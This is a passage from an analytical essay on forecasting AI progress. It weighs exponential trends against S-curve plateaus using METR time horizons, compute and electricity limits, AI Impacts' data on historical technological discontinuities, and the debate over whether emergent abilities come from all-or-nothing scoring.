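Jones's claim that the progress was steady has better support. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for jumps in the rating of the best program between 1984 and 2018. It found none worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and only one notable jump, worth four years, in 2008. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to beating everyone. The change was more sudden for any one player, who went from winning easily to losing badly within a fraction of that time.

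Jones's last example is his own job. In 2024, he and other long-serving staff at Anthropic answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. Claude began answering some of them that December. Six months later, Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. This is one person's account of one task, but it shows how quickly people can switch when the alternative needs no new equipment or training.

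Each replacement ends when nothing is left to replace, as with horses. The total impact keeps accelerating only if a steadily improving technology crosses more thresholds each year than the year before, or more valuable ones.

### Altman's claim about value

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argues in *Three Observations* (2025) that AI's value will accelerate in this way. He claims that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

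Because intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, each equal step in intelligence takes, say, ten times more resources than the step before. The table compares this growth in resources with three ways value might grow.

| Steps in intelligence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources needed | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Value, if each step triples it | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
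| Value, if each step multiplies it by ten | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Value, if steps multiply it by 3, 9, 27 and 81 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 729 | 59,049 |

Value that triples with each tenfold increase in resources grows exponentially, but investors would still lose money, because after four steps they would have spent 10,000 times as much to get 81 times the value. They need at least a tenfold gain per step. Superexponential value eventually grows that fast, but in this example only at the fourth step. Altman's conclusion therefore depends on how steep the curve is now as well as on its shape. Cheaper computing and better algorithms reduce the gain investors need, since a tenfold increase in effective resources then costs less than ten times as much.

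Altman's essay contains no measurements of value, but time horizons offer a partial check. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* cites research by Whitfill and colleagues in which compute and time horizons both grew about three- to fourfold a year, so task length increased roughly in proportion to compute. If a ten-hour task is worth ten times as much as a one-hour task, value also grows only in proportion to compute. For Altman to be right, long tasks must be worth more per hour than short ones. That's plausible where an agent can finish a whole project without supervision, but it's an assumption that time horizons can't confirm.

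Demand also has to grow enough to offset falling prices. When the price of a service falls tenfold, total spending on it rises only if people use more than ten times as much. At Anthropic, by Jones's figures, the number of questions answered rose about eightfold while the system doing the work cost a thousandth as much as he did. If the cost per answer fell by the same factor, total spending on answers fell by about 99%. The new employees presumably gained a lot, but a business that sold answers would have shrunk. Employees didn't pay for answers before or after the change, so this is only weak evidence about demand. For AI's value to grow superexponentially, each increase in intelligence has to create new uses faster than existing ones become saturated. For investment to continue, developers must be able to charge for enough of that value.

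### The work that AI can't do yet

Economists such as Charles Jones, who co-wrote "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", object that any essential work AI can't do becomes a weak link that limits total output, however abundant everything else becomes.

Suppose a study takes ten necessary steps of one hour each, and every year AI takes over one more step and does it instantly and for free. People spend the time they save on the remaining steps.

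| Steps automated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work per study | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Studies per person, relative to the start | 1 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

With nine steps automated, output is ten times as high, and improving how AI does those steps can't raise it further. If AI does them ten times as fast as people instead of instantly, output rises only 5.3-fold. The same applies to a whole economy. If AI does work that makes up 5% of all costs for free, output rises by about 5%, unless people can rearrange production to use more of that work and less of everything else.

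This is a good argument against reading an eightfold rise in the time horizon as an eightfold rise in output, but the effects can still become large. When AI does k of the ten steps, output is 10/(10 − k) times its old level, which is a hyperbola. Automating the first step raises output by 11%, and automating the ninth doubles it, so steady progress through the list has small effects for years and very large ones at the end. If the last steps are much harder to automate than the first, the wait between them gets longer and the acceleration weakens or disappears. If one step always needs a person, output stops rising at ten times its old level.

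Altman partly allows for this. He expects some industries to change very little, and he expects the prices of many goods to fall dramatically while land and other limited resources become much more expensive. The weak-links argument implies the same rise in price for anything essential that AI can't supply.

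## S-curves, ceilings and the case for levelling off

If one essential step always needs a person, automation can raise output only up to a limit. Technologies have hit many other limits, and people who expect AI to level off often point to that history.

### Why growth slows

Processor clock speeds ran into a physical limit. The power a chip uses rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. Until about 2004, engineers could lower the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors, so chips ran faster without getting much hotter. Then the voltage got so low that transistors leaked current even when switched off, so engineers couldn't lower it much further. Desktop processors had nearly reached 4 gigahertz by then, and 20 years later the fastest ran at only a little over 6. The limit didn't apply to every measure of chips, since the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling.

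Aircraft speeds stopped rising for both physical and economic reasons. Ayres explains that turbulence increases sharply near the speed of sound, so going faster takes far more power, and speed did not keep rising roughly in step with engine power as people once assumed it would. Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger as slower airliners and lost money even at premium fares. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. He thinks it stopped because the last type of engine reached its limits and nobody was willing to pay for a better one.

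Researchers can also use up the good ideas in a field. Ayres gives figures for rayon cord, which strengthens tyres. The first $60 million of research improved its performance by 800%, the next $15 million by 25% and the last $25 million by 5%. The gain per million dollars fell from 13% to 0.2%. In oil refining, the first process for cracking heavy oil into petrol cost $92,000 to develop. The next three cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and each improved the fuel by 20% to 35%.

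Adoption stops growing once a market is saturated, even if the product keeps improving. *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Wagenvoort, 2026), reports that electric cars rose from 22% of new cars sold in Norway in 2015 to 80% in 2021. The share almost quadrupled in six years, but it can't do so again because it can't exceed 100%.

Growth that depends on an expanding input slows when the input expands more slowly. World population is the largest example. Economic growth could speed up as long as more output led to more people. It stopped speeding up soon after population growth peaked in the 1960s.

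Anyone could have known the ceiling for Norway's car market in advance, but most ceilings are harder to see. Ayres thinks the chemical company DuPont didn't realize how close nylon tyre cord was to its limits while rival firms were improving polyester. Nobody knows where the ceiling for AI is, or which of these limits would set it.

### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

Suppose three quantities start at 1 and grow at a rate of 0.7 a year, which doubles them about once a year. One has no ceiling, and the other two follow S-curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 100.

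| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 4.1 | 16.4 | 66.7 | 270 | 1,097 |
| S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | 1 | 4.0 | 16.2 | 62.6 | 213 | 523 |
| S-curve, ceiling 100 | 1 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 40.2 | 73 | 92 |

After four years, the three are nearly equal, although one of the ceilings is ten times as high as the other. For curves that start at 1, the gap follows a simple rule:

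exponential / S-curve = 1 + (exp(k·t) − 1)/C

An S-curve with ceiling C falls to half the exponential it first follows only when that exponential reaches C, and by then the S-curve is about halfway up. METR (2026) reports that its time horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. A single measurement with that much error can't reveal a ceiling until the S-curve is near this halfway mark, its inflection point.

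Even with many measurements, estimates of an S-curve's ceiling can be far too low if the data cover only the early part of the curve. Wagenvoort simulated S-curves with a known ceiling, added random noise and then estimated the ceiling from 50 data points, repeating this 10,000 times for each stage of the curve. When the data ended at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was about 0.4 times the true value, even though the method matched the kind of noise in the data. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55 times the true ceiling. The bias persisted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve.

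Estimates of the growth rate, though, were about right from the beginning. Early data points show how fast something is growing, but a low ceiling and a high one fit them almost equally well. The median estimate also put the inflection point seven years ahead when it was ten years away. Forecasters who fit S-curves to young technologies will therefore tend to predict a plateau that is too low and too early.

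Wagenvoort corrects for this by simulating new data with the estimated growth rate and noise, measuring how far the estimated ceilings fall short, and scaling up the original estimate to match. At 5% of the ceiling, this brought the median estimate close to the true value. But the correction requires knowing what kind of noise the data contain and works less well when the noise is large. In real data on solar power, the noise was about five times as large as in the main simulations.

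Another part of the thesis uses 120 historical growth curves to estimate how a new technology is likely to grow. For solar power in 2050, it gives a median of about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year and a 90% range from 13,000 to 470,000. The top of that range is 36 times the bottom, even though solar has a 50-year record. The record for AI time horizons is much shorter, starting only in 2019.

### A plateau in AI time horizons

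For much the same reason, METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its horizons. It explains on its page of current results that growth shows no sign of slowing, and that when the data covers only the left side of the curve, small differences in it can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one anyway. They used METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve was

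horizon = C/(1 + exp(−k·(t − t0)))

where t0 is the date of the inflection point. METR's original paper had also tried an S-curve and put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues got 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 was released two months after that point, and METR had estimated its time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. A curve that passes close to GPT-5 therefore has a ceiling of at most about four and a half hours.

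The result depends heavily on fitting the horizons themselves and not their logarithms. Suppose a curve predicts 8 minutes for an early model that METR measured at 4, and 140 minutes for a later one that METR measured at 160. The squared errors in minutes are 16 and 400, so the second error counts 25 times as much, even though the first prediction is double the measured value and the second is only an eighth too low. With logarithms, the first error counts 27 times as much as the second.

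A fit in minutes is therefore mostly a fit to the last few models. Over such a short period, an exponential and the middle of an S-curve both look fairly straight, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. METR and Epoch AI both use logarithms, which suit data whose errors grow in proportion to the values. Wagenvoort's simulations also had a mismatch of this kind, because the non-linear least-squares fit assumed errors of constant size although the noise was roughly proportional at first. At 5% of the ceiling, the middle half of the estimates ranged from a fifth of the true value to 20 times it.

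Logarithms also provide a direct check on the curve. On an S-curve with its inflection point in June 2025, doubling times should have lengthened well before that date, but METR's doubling times shortened.

Equal multiples of the horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, uses 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time people need. Difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If models had become able to handle harder tasks at a steady rate, their horizons should have grown more slowly after passing 30 minutes. Growth didn't slow, which is further evidence against a plateau.

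Ge and colleagues acknowledge many of the weaknesses. They tested their curves only on the data they had used to fit them. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they note that the comparison is unfair because METR's curve minimized errors in logarithms. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and present the plateau as an equally serious alternative, not as a forecast. The conference version has a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but it still disclaims any rigorous forecast and calls for better ways to evaluate forecasts.

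### The horizons that came next

The paper is dated 9 February 2026, and a test of it came on 20 February, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results. After METR fixed a mistake in its method, the model's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes.

That isn't directly comparable with a ceiling of four and a half hours, because METR had switched to a larger set of tasks. On the new tasks, METR (2026) put GPT-5 at 3 hours 34 minutes, which scales the ceiling up to about seven hours. Opus 4.6 was still well above it, but METR found that its horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Almost all the difference came from a handful of research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine. Other reasonable ways of fitting the data lower the figure by up to 35%. So in February a defender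 of the S-curve could still have argued that Opus 4.6 was roughly at the ceiling.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above that. But the measurement would have to be too high by more than a factor of two for a seven-hour ceiling to be right, so the simple S-curve had failed within three months.

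The paper's 15 models don't include Claude Opus 4.5, although METR had published a horizon for it in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. On the new tasks, its horizon was about one and a half times GPT-5's, so including it would probably have moved the inflection point later.

The exponential didn't predict these results well either. Starting from GPT-5's horizon on the new tasks, doubling every seven months would have given a horizon of about six and a half hours by February 2026. People who expected fast progress were surprised too. A researcher who had since joined METR wrote in Planned Obsolescence that software engineering forecasts made on 14 January already felt "much too conservative" a month later.

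### Forecasts that flattened too early

Alexander ranks the S-curve paper first in a list of forecasts that wrongly predicted a trend would flatten. Second are forecasts of solar power, which year after year showed new installations levelling off, though installations kept growing at the same rate. Third are the United Nations' repeated predictions that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling. He accepts that every exponential must end eventually, but argues that this doesn't tell you when, and that the end needn't come at the time of the forecast.

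In 1987 Ayres wrote that chess computers were still significantly worse than the best players, that their progress had slowed, and that nobody was still predicting when they would catch up. Deep Blue beat Kasparov ten years later, and AI Impacts found no long plateau in chess computers' ratings for that period.

These cases are all hand-picked, and people also make the opposite mistake. Ayres describes how scientists expected controlled nuclear fusion to follow soon after the hydrogen bomb, but the expected date for a working power plant receded year by year. Farmer and Lafond's thousands of cost forecasts are better evidence for Alexander's side because they cover many technologies and the trends rarely broke, though most of the records are short.

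### Will a trend last about as long again?

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. For people who don't understand the process, he recommends Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The reasoning is that you're equally likely to come across a trend at any point in its life. If it has lasted t years so far, then

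chance that it lasts at least s more years = t/(t + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts another seven years is 7/14, or 50%. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. (He describes seven years as the average, but it's the median. With this formula, the average is infinite.)

The rule would have failed badly for the speed of mass travel, which by Gordon's account rose from 1860 to 1958. In 1958 it would have given even odds that speeds would keep rising for another 98 years, but they stopped rising almost at once. It would have failed in the other direction for chip density, which by 1980 had been growing for nine years, counting from 1971. The rule would have given even odds that this growth would end by 1989, but density kept growing at about the same rate until at least 2014.

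Neither failure is surprising, because the median forecast of how long any trend will last is too short in the first half of the trend's life and too long in the second. Someone who checks at a random moment in that life will therefore find the forecast too short half the time. But people usually ask when a trend has become impressive or when they think they can see an obstacle ahead, rather than at random.

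The answer also depends on when the trend began. By Epoch AI's index, the current faster pace began around April 2024. Because that trend is only about two years old, the chance of a change within two years rises from 22% to 50%. The change could also be a speed-up, as it was when METR's seven-month doubling time ended because progress got faster.

The rule is still useful against someone who claims, without further argument, that AI is about to level off. It gives no reason to expect a plateau this year rather than several years from now. But it's much weaker than evidence about what drives the trend, such as how long developers can keep adding computing power.

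### Do successive S-curves add up to an exponential?

Kurzweil's answer to the S-curve is that a new method takes over when the old one reaches its limit. Whether overall performance then grows exponentially depends on how much each method adds and how often a new one arrives. Suppose performance starts at 1 and a new method arrives every ten years.

| Performance after method number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
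|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each multiplies performance by 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Each adds 9 | 10 | 19 | 28 | 37 |
| They multiply it by 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 | 10 | 50 | 125 | 156 |

The first row grows exponentially, the second grows linearly, and the third levels off. Growth in the first row would also be slower than exponential if each method took longer to arrive than the one before. So a chain of S-curves is exponential only if new methods bring equal multiples at equal intervals, and the shape of an S-curve doesn't guarantee that.

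Ge and colleagues built a second model on this idea, in which a language model's horizon is the product of its basic abilities and its ability to reason:

horizon = c·base·(1 + d·reasoning)

Here base and reasoning are separate S-curves, and c and d are constants. For models not trained to reason, the bracket equals 1. They estimated that base abilities passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and that reasoning abilities would pass theirs on 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning kept overall progress going as growth in base abilities began to slow.

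The second date was more than six months after the newest model in their data, so it relies on the kind of extrapolation that makes S-curves unreliable. This forecasting model roughly matched METR's exponential until July 2026 and predicted a plateau only after that. The horizons published in the spring are therefore much weaker evidence against it than against the single S-curve, though they were higher than both forecasts.

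The paper also includes a theorem about the product of k S-curves, each with a ceiling of 1, whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time. Before the first inflection point, every curve grows at a rate of about 1, so the product grows at a rate of about k. Each time a curve passes its inflection point, it largely stops adding to the growth rate, which drops by about 1. With four curves, the rate goes from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and then 0. After the last inflection point, the product is between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

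Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as exponential growth with a shrinking base, meaning growth that keeps slowing. The theorem therefore doesn't show that staggered S-curves look exponential. All k technologies are already growing at the start, and no new ones join them. In their model of reasoning, by contrast, reasoning adds nothing until it arrives. A series of such arrivals could sustain exponential growth for as long as the series continued.

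When a technology nears its limits, a successor sometimes takes over and sometimes does not. Nylon replaced rayon in tyres as rayon ran out of improvements, and polyester then overtook nylon. In aircraft, nobody funded the next engine. In computing, graphics processors took over from ordinary ones, but prices have fallen more slowly since. Ayres argues that experts can often foresee a breakthrough but that its exact timing is very hard to predict.

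For AI, the main uncertainty is therefore the next method. Ge and colleagues argue that exponential growth will end unless there is another advance as large as reasoning, and they leave others to judge how likely that is. A single shift from one method to another is too little evidence to settle how likely the next one is.

### How long AI's inputs can keep growing

The supply of computing power is easier to forecast than the supply of ideas, because computing power requires money and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for training has grown fourfold a year. By Coyle and Hampton's figures, the computing that graphics processors provide per dollar has recently doubled about every 3.7 years. If both trends continue, spending on the largest training run will have to grow about 3.3-fold a year.

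| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years from now | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 9.6 |

The last figure is roughly what the whole world economy produces in a year. Better chips would delay this only slightly. If computing per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, as it did for graphics processors between 2006 and 2015, the trillion-dollar run would come after 6.5 years instead of 5.8. Compute can therefore keep growing at its current rate for a few more years, but almost certainly not for ten, unless AI itself makes the economy much larger.

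Electricity sets a similar limit. Suppose chips do 40% more computing per unit of electricity each year. If compute grows fourfold each year, the power required then grows 2.9-fold each year. If the largest run now used one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, the largest run four years later would need 67 gigawatts. Developers could spread a run over many sites or let it take longer, but they would still need the power stations to supply it.

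Published estimates point to the same period. Alexander reports that forecasters who model these inputs expect AI to keep scaling at the current rate for another few years, and possibly faster after that if AI speeds up its own development. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that the growth of time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. That is close to Ord's forecast.

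None of this implies a ceiling on what AI can do. Even if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms would still bring gains, though each year's gains would probably be less than half as large as they are now.

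## Sudden jumps in the history of technology

A shortage of computing power would slow AI gradually. Technologies can also jump ahead suddenly, when a single invention puts them decades ahead of their previous trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years collecting examples of such jumps.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump, or discontinuity, by how early the new record arrived. On a linear trend,

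size of jump in years = (new record − old record)/(average yearly gain) − years since the old record

Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The first one, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record temperature was 35 kelvin, an average gain of 0.41 a year. In 1987 a new compound raised it to 93. At the old pace that 58-degree gain would have taken 141 years instead of one, so the jump put the record 140 years ahead of that pace.

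The number of years of progress a jump represents depends on the assumed trend. If the earlier records followed an exponential, the same jump represents less than 35 years of progress. AI Impacts (2019) explains that researchers chose whichever of the two trends they judged to be the better fit to the data up to that point.

A jump can equal many years of progress without being a big improvement if the earlier trend was slow. The Eiffel Tower was 1.8 times as tall as the previous record holder, the Washington Monument. But the record had risen by an average of only 1.4 centimetres a year since 10,000 BC, so the tower counts as more than 9,000 years of progress at that rate.

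### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts gathered about 90 suggested examples of sudden jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of graphs with abrupt changes. It never finished investigating about 50 of them. The rest of the work covers 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of those trends contained a jump of at least ten years' worth of progress, and 15 contained a jump of at least a hundred years' worth.

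Many of these jumps come from sparse or erratic data, where a large departure from the trend isn't surprising, so the researchers also judged whether each jump clearly broke an established trend. Ten events caused all of the clear jumps of a century or more, across twelve trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes these events.

| Event | Year | Measure | New record ÷ old record | Jump, years |
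|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | 4.8 | 8,500 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | about 5 | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 32 | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 78 | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 2.5 | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 4.1 | 351 |
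| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | 1.9 | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | 2,400 | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon's crossing | 35 | about 500 |
| Yttrium-based superconductor | 1987 | Working temperature | 2.7 | 140 |

Another five events caused clear jumps of ten to a hundred years of progress. Several famous inventions caused none in the measures AI Impacts checked. US deaths from syphilis fell fastest shortly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 came after two obscure gins that seem to have been bigger advances, though the records are poor.

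Some of the jumps came from steady progress that the measure had left out. Aircraft couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners reached around 1909, so with enough range it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. By the time an aircraft had the range, in 1919, it crossed four times as fast as the best liner, and the record showed 16 years of improvement all at once.

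The missile is a similar case. It coasts for most of its flight, so it has to start fast to travel far. Grace calculates that a missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots for even the shortest Atlantic crossing, while the fastest earlier crossing in the data averaged 288. Anyone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted that the first one with enough range would break the record by a wide margin.

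Other jumps happened because somebody spent heavily on one feature, as with the size of the steamship Great Eastern. The ship never filled its holds and lost money for years. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend for British warships, which had been growing hyperbolically, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Builders took about 40 years to produce a bigger ship.

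### Nuclear explosives

Before 1945 explosives had improved very slowly. Weight for weight, early gunpowder was about half as powerful as TNT, and the best explosive of 1942 was 1.85 times as powerful. That is a doubling about every 600 years. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, even counting the weight of the whole bomb. It was therefore about 2,400 times as powerful as the previous record holder, an improvement of just over 11 doublings. At the old rate this would have taken about 6,800 years, which AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rounds to 7,000. (If you assume linear progress instead, it would have taken 3.8 million years.)

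Nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power mainly because nuclear reactions release far more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, and there was nothing in between for engineers to build. Money also mattered, since the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices. Progress didn't return to its old pace afterwards. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that by 1960 the best weapons were five million times as powerful as TNT.

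Cost shows no such jump. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton, and ammonium nitrate with the same explosive energy cost $5,600. An additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with the development cost spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. The comparison is rough, because the conventional prices cover only the explosive material and the bomb's price comes from an anecdote. But there's no sign that nuclear weapons were cheaper at first, let alone thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend.

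AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the measures people care about most may advance smoothly because people search hard for ways to improve them, and there are usually many small improvements to find. Armies cared about energy per kilogram, but they cared more about cost.

### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts found clear jumps of a century or more of progress in 32% of the trends it examined. The researchers went looking for jumps, so a trend picked at random would be less likely to contain one, and they describe their rates as a loose upper bound. They may also have missed some jumps, because they examined only part of the history of some trends.

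Farmer and Lafond found few large breaks in their cost data, though they weren't looking for jumps. Part of the difference may be that cost advances more smoothly than other measures. In AI Impacts' data, 16 features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, counting the unclear ones, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. Three measures of overall value for money had none, though jumps would have been hard to detect in them.

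On average, each trend had a clear jump, worth a century or more of progress at its earlier rate, about once in a thousand years. At that frequency, a given trend has a 1% chance of a jump in any decade, and someone following 100 trends should expect to see about one jump per decade. There are hundreds of AI benchmarks, so a jump on one of them is weak evidence of a jump in AI as a whole.

### Faster progress without a jump

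A jump may also be a sign that the rate of progress is changing. The rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump, though Grace made this count quickly and thinks it needs checking. After 1987, for example, the superconductor record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, 14 times the old rate. But some jumps were clearly not followed by faster progress. Within about a century of the Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptians had built a pyramid more than twice as tall, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

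Progress can also speed up without any jump. *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (Lienhard, 1979) estimated how fast 14 technologies improved. The table converts some of the results into doubling times.

| Technology | Measure | Period | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 31 |
| Steam power | Fuel efficiency | 1742–1850 | 23 |
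| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 34 |
| Electric light | Light per watt | 1880–1960 | 11 |
| Air transport | Speed | 1884–1967 | 9 |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets | Height | 1926–1957 | 3 |
| Integrated circuits | Components | 1959–1976 | 1 |

Lienhard found that each technology improved at a constant rate until it was replaced or reached its limits. Land vehicles kept doubling in speed about every 34 years, even after aircraft overtook them. Progress sped up because new technologies improved faster than old ones had. Technologies that began before the 1830s all improved at similar rates, but among later ones the doubling time halved about every 25 years.

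The change in the 1830s was a change in slope, since no measure suddenly jumped then. It also fell within the Industrial Revolution, when world output began to grow faster.

The evidence is thin, though. Only four of the 14 technologies began before the 1830s. The records for several of the newest cover only 17 to 31 years, when those technologies were young and improving quickly, and nobody would have picked a new technology that barely improved. The trend also extrapolates poorly. By Lienhard's formula, a technology that began in 2019 should double about every eight weeks, but METR found that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since that year.

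Lienhard left out the size of ships, the height of buildings and the span of bridges because he doubted that engineers were strongly motivated to increase them. Three of AI Impacts' ten large jumps are in those measures.

### How a test score can create a jump

Test scores follow an S-curve as ability rises, so steady improvement can look like a jump. If a model starts at 0.5% and its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) triple every month, its score will rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off.

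| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, % | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 12 | 29 | 55 | 79 | 92 | 97 |

The logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line, but the score looks flat for two months, then rises sharply and levels off. Designers of new benchmarks usually choose problems that current models fail, so the score starts on the flat part of the curve and is likely to rise suddenly later.

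Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games that people can solve, have followed almost exactly this path. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model scored 0.50% when the test was released in March. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, about four months later. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The odds of success implied by these scores roughly tripled each month in both periods, so the scores show no sign of a break between March and September. But three scores from different models can't establish a trend, and treating a score as a chance of success is a simplification.

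The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard test software, which the foundation considers the fair basis for comparing models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with other software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Measured by the odds, changing the software raised the score more than almost six months of new models did. Much of the difference between the March score and 99.9% therefore comes from the software rather than from progress between models.

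The S-curve explains why the rise looks sudden but not why it happened so fast. By Epoch AI's formula, a rise from 5% to 95% on the original ARC-AGI would take about two years if the ECI rose by 15 points a year. At the pace seen on ARC-AGI-3, the same rise would take between five and six months. Developers may have worked specifically on this kind of task, or the games may be so similar in difficulty that a model able to solve one can soon solve most.

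The scores people compare on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, come from two versions of the set. At the launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra then scored 97.6% on the corrected set.

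The corrections probably explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would have scored only about 9% on the rest. The corrections matter more for the best models, because uncorrected errors could have held down their scores and made progress seem to level off.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same issue came up earlier with language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't. On multi-digit arithmetic, for example, small models scored near zero, but scores rose steeply beyond a certain size. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

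Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all of them are right. A model that gets 50% of digits right gets 3% of answers right. At 70% per digit it gets 17%, at 90% it gets 59%, and at 98% it gets 90%. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden rises in arithmetic scores became smooth. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they counted in a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

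Scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. But in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-curve that can be predicted from weaker models.

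Schaeffer and colleagues therefore seem mostly right about forecasting. But the all-or-nothing score may still be the one that matters for impact, because someone who needs a correct sum has little use for an answer with four of its five digits right.

### Would weaker AI transform the economy first?

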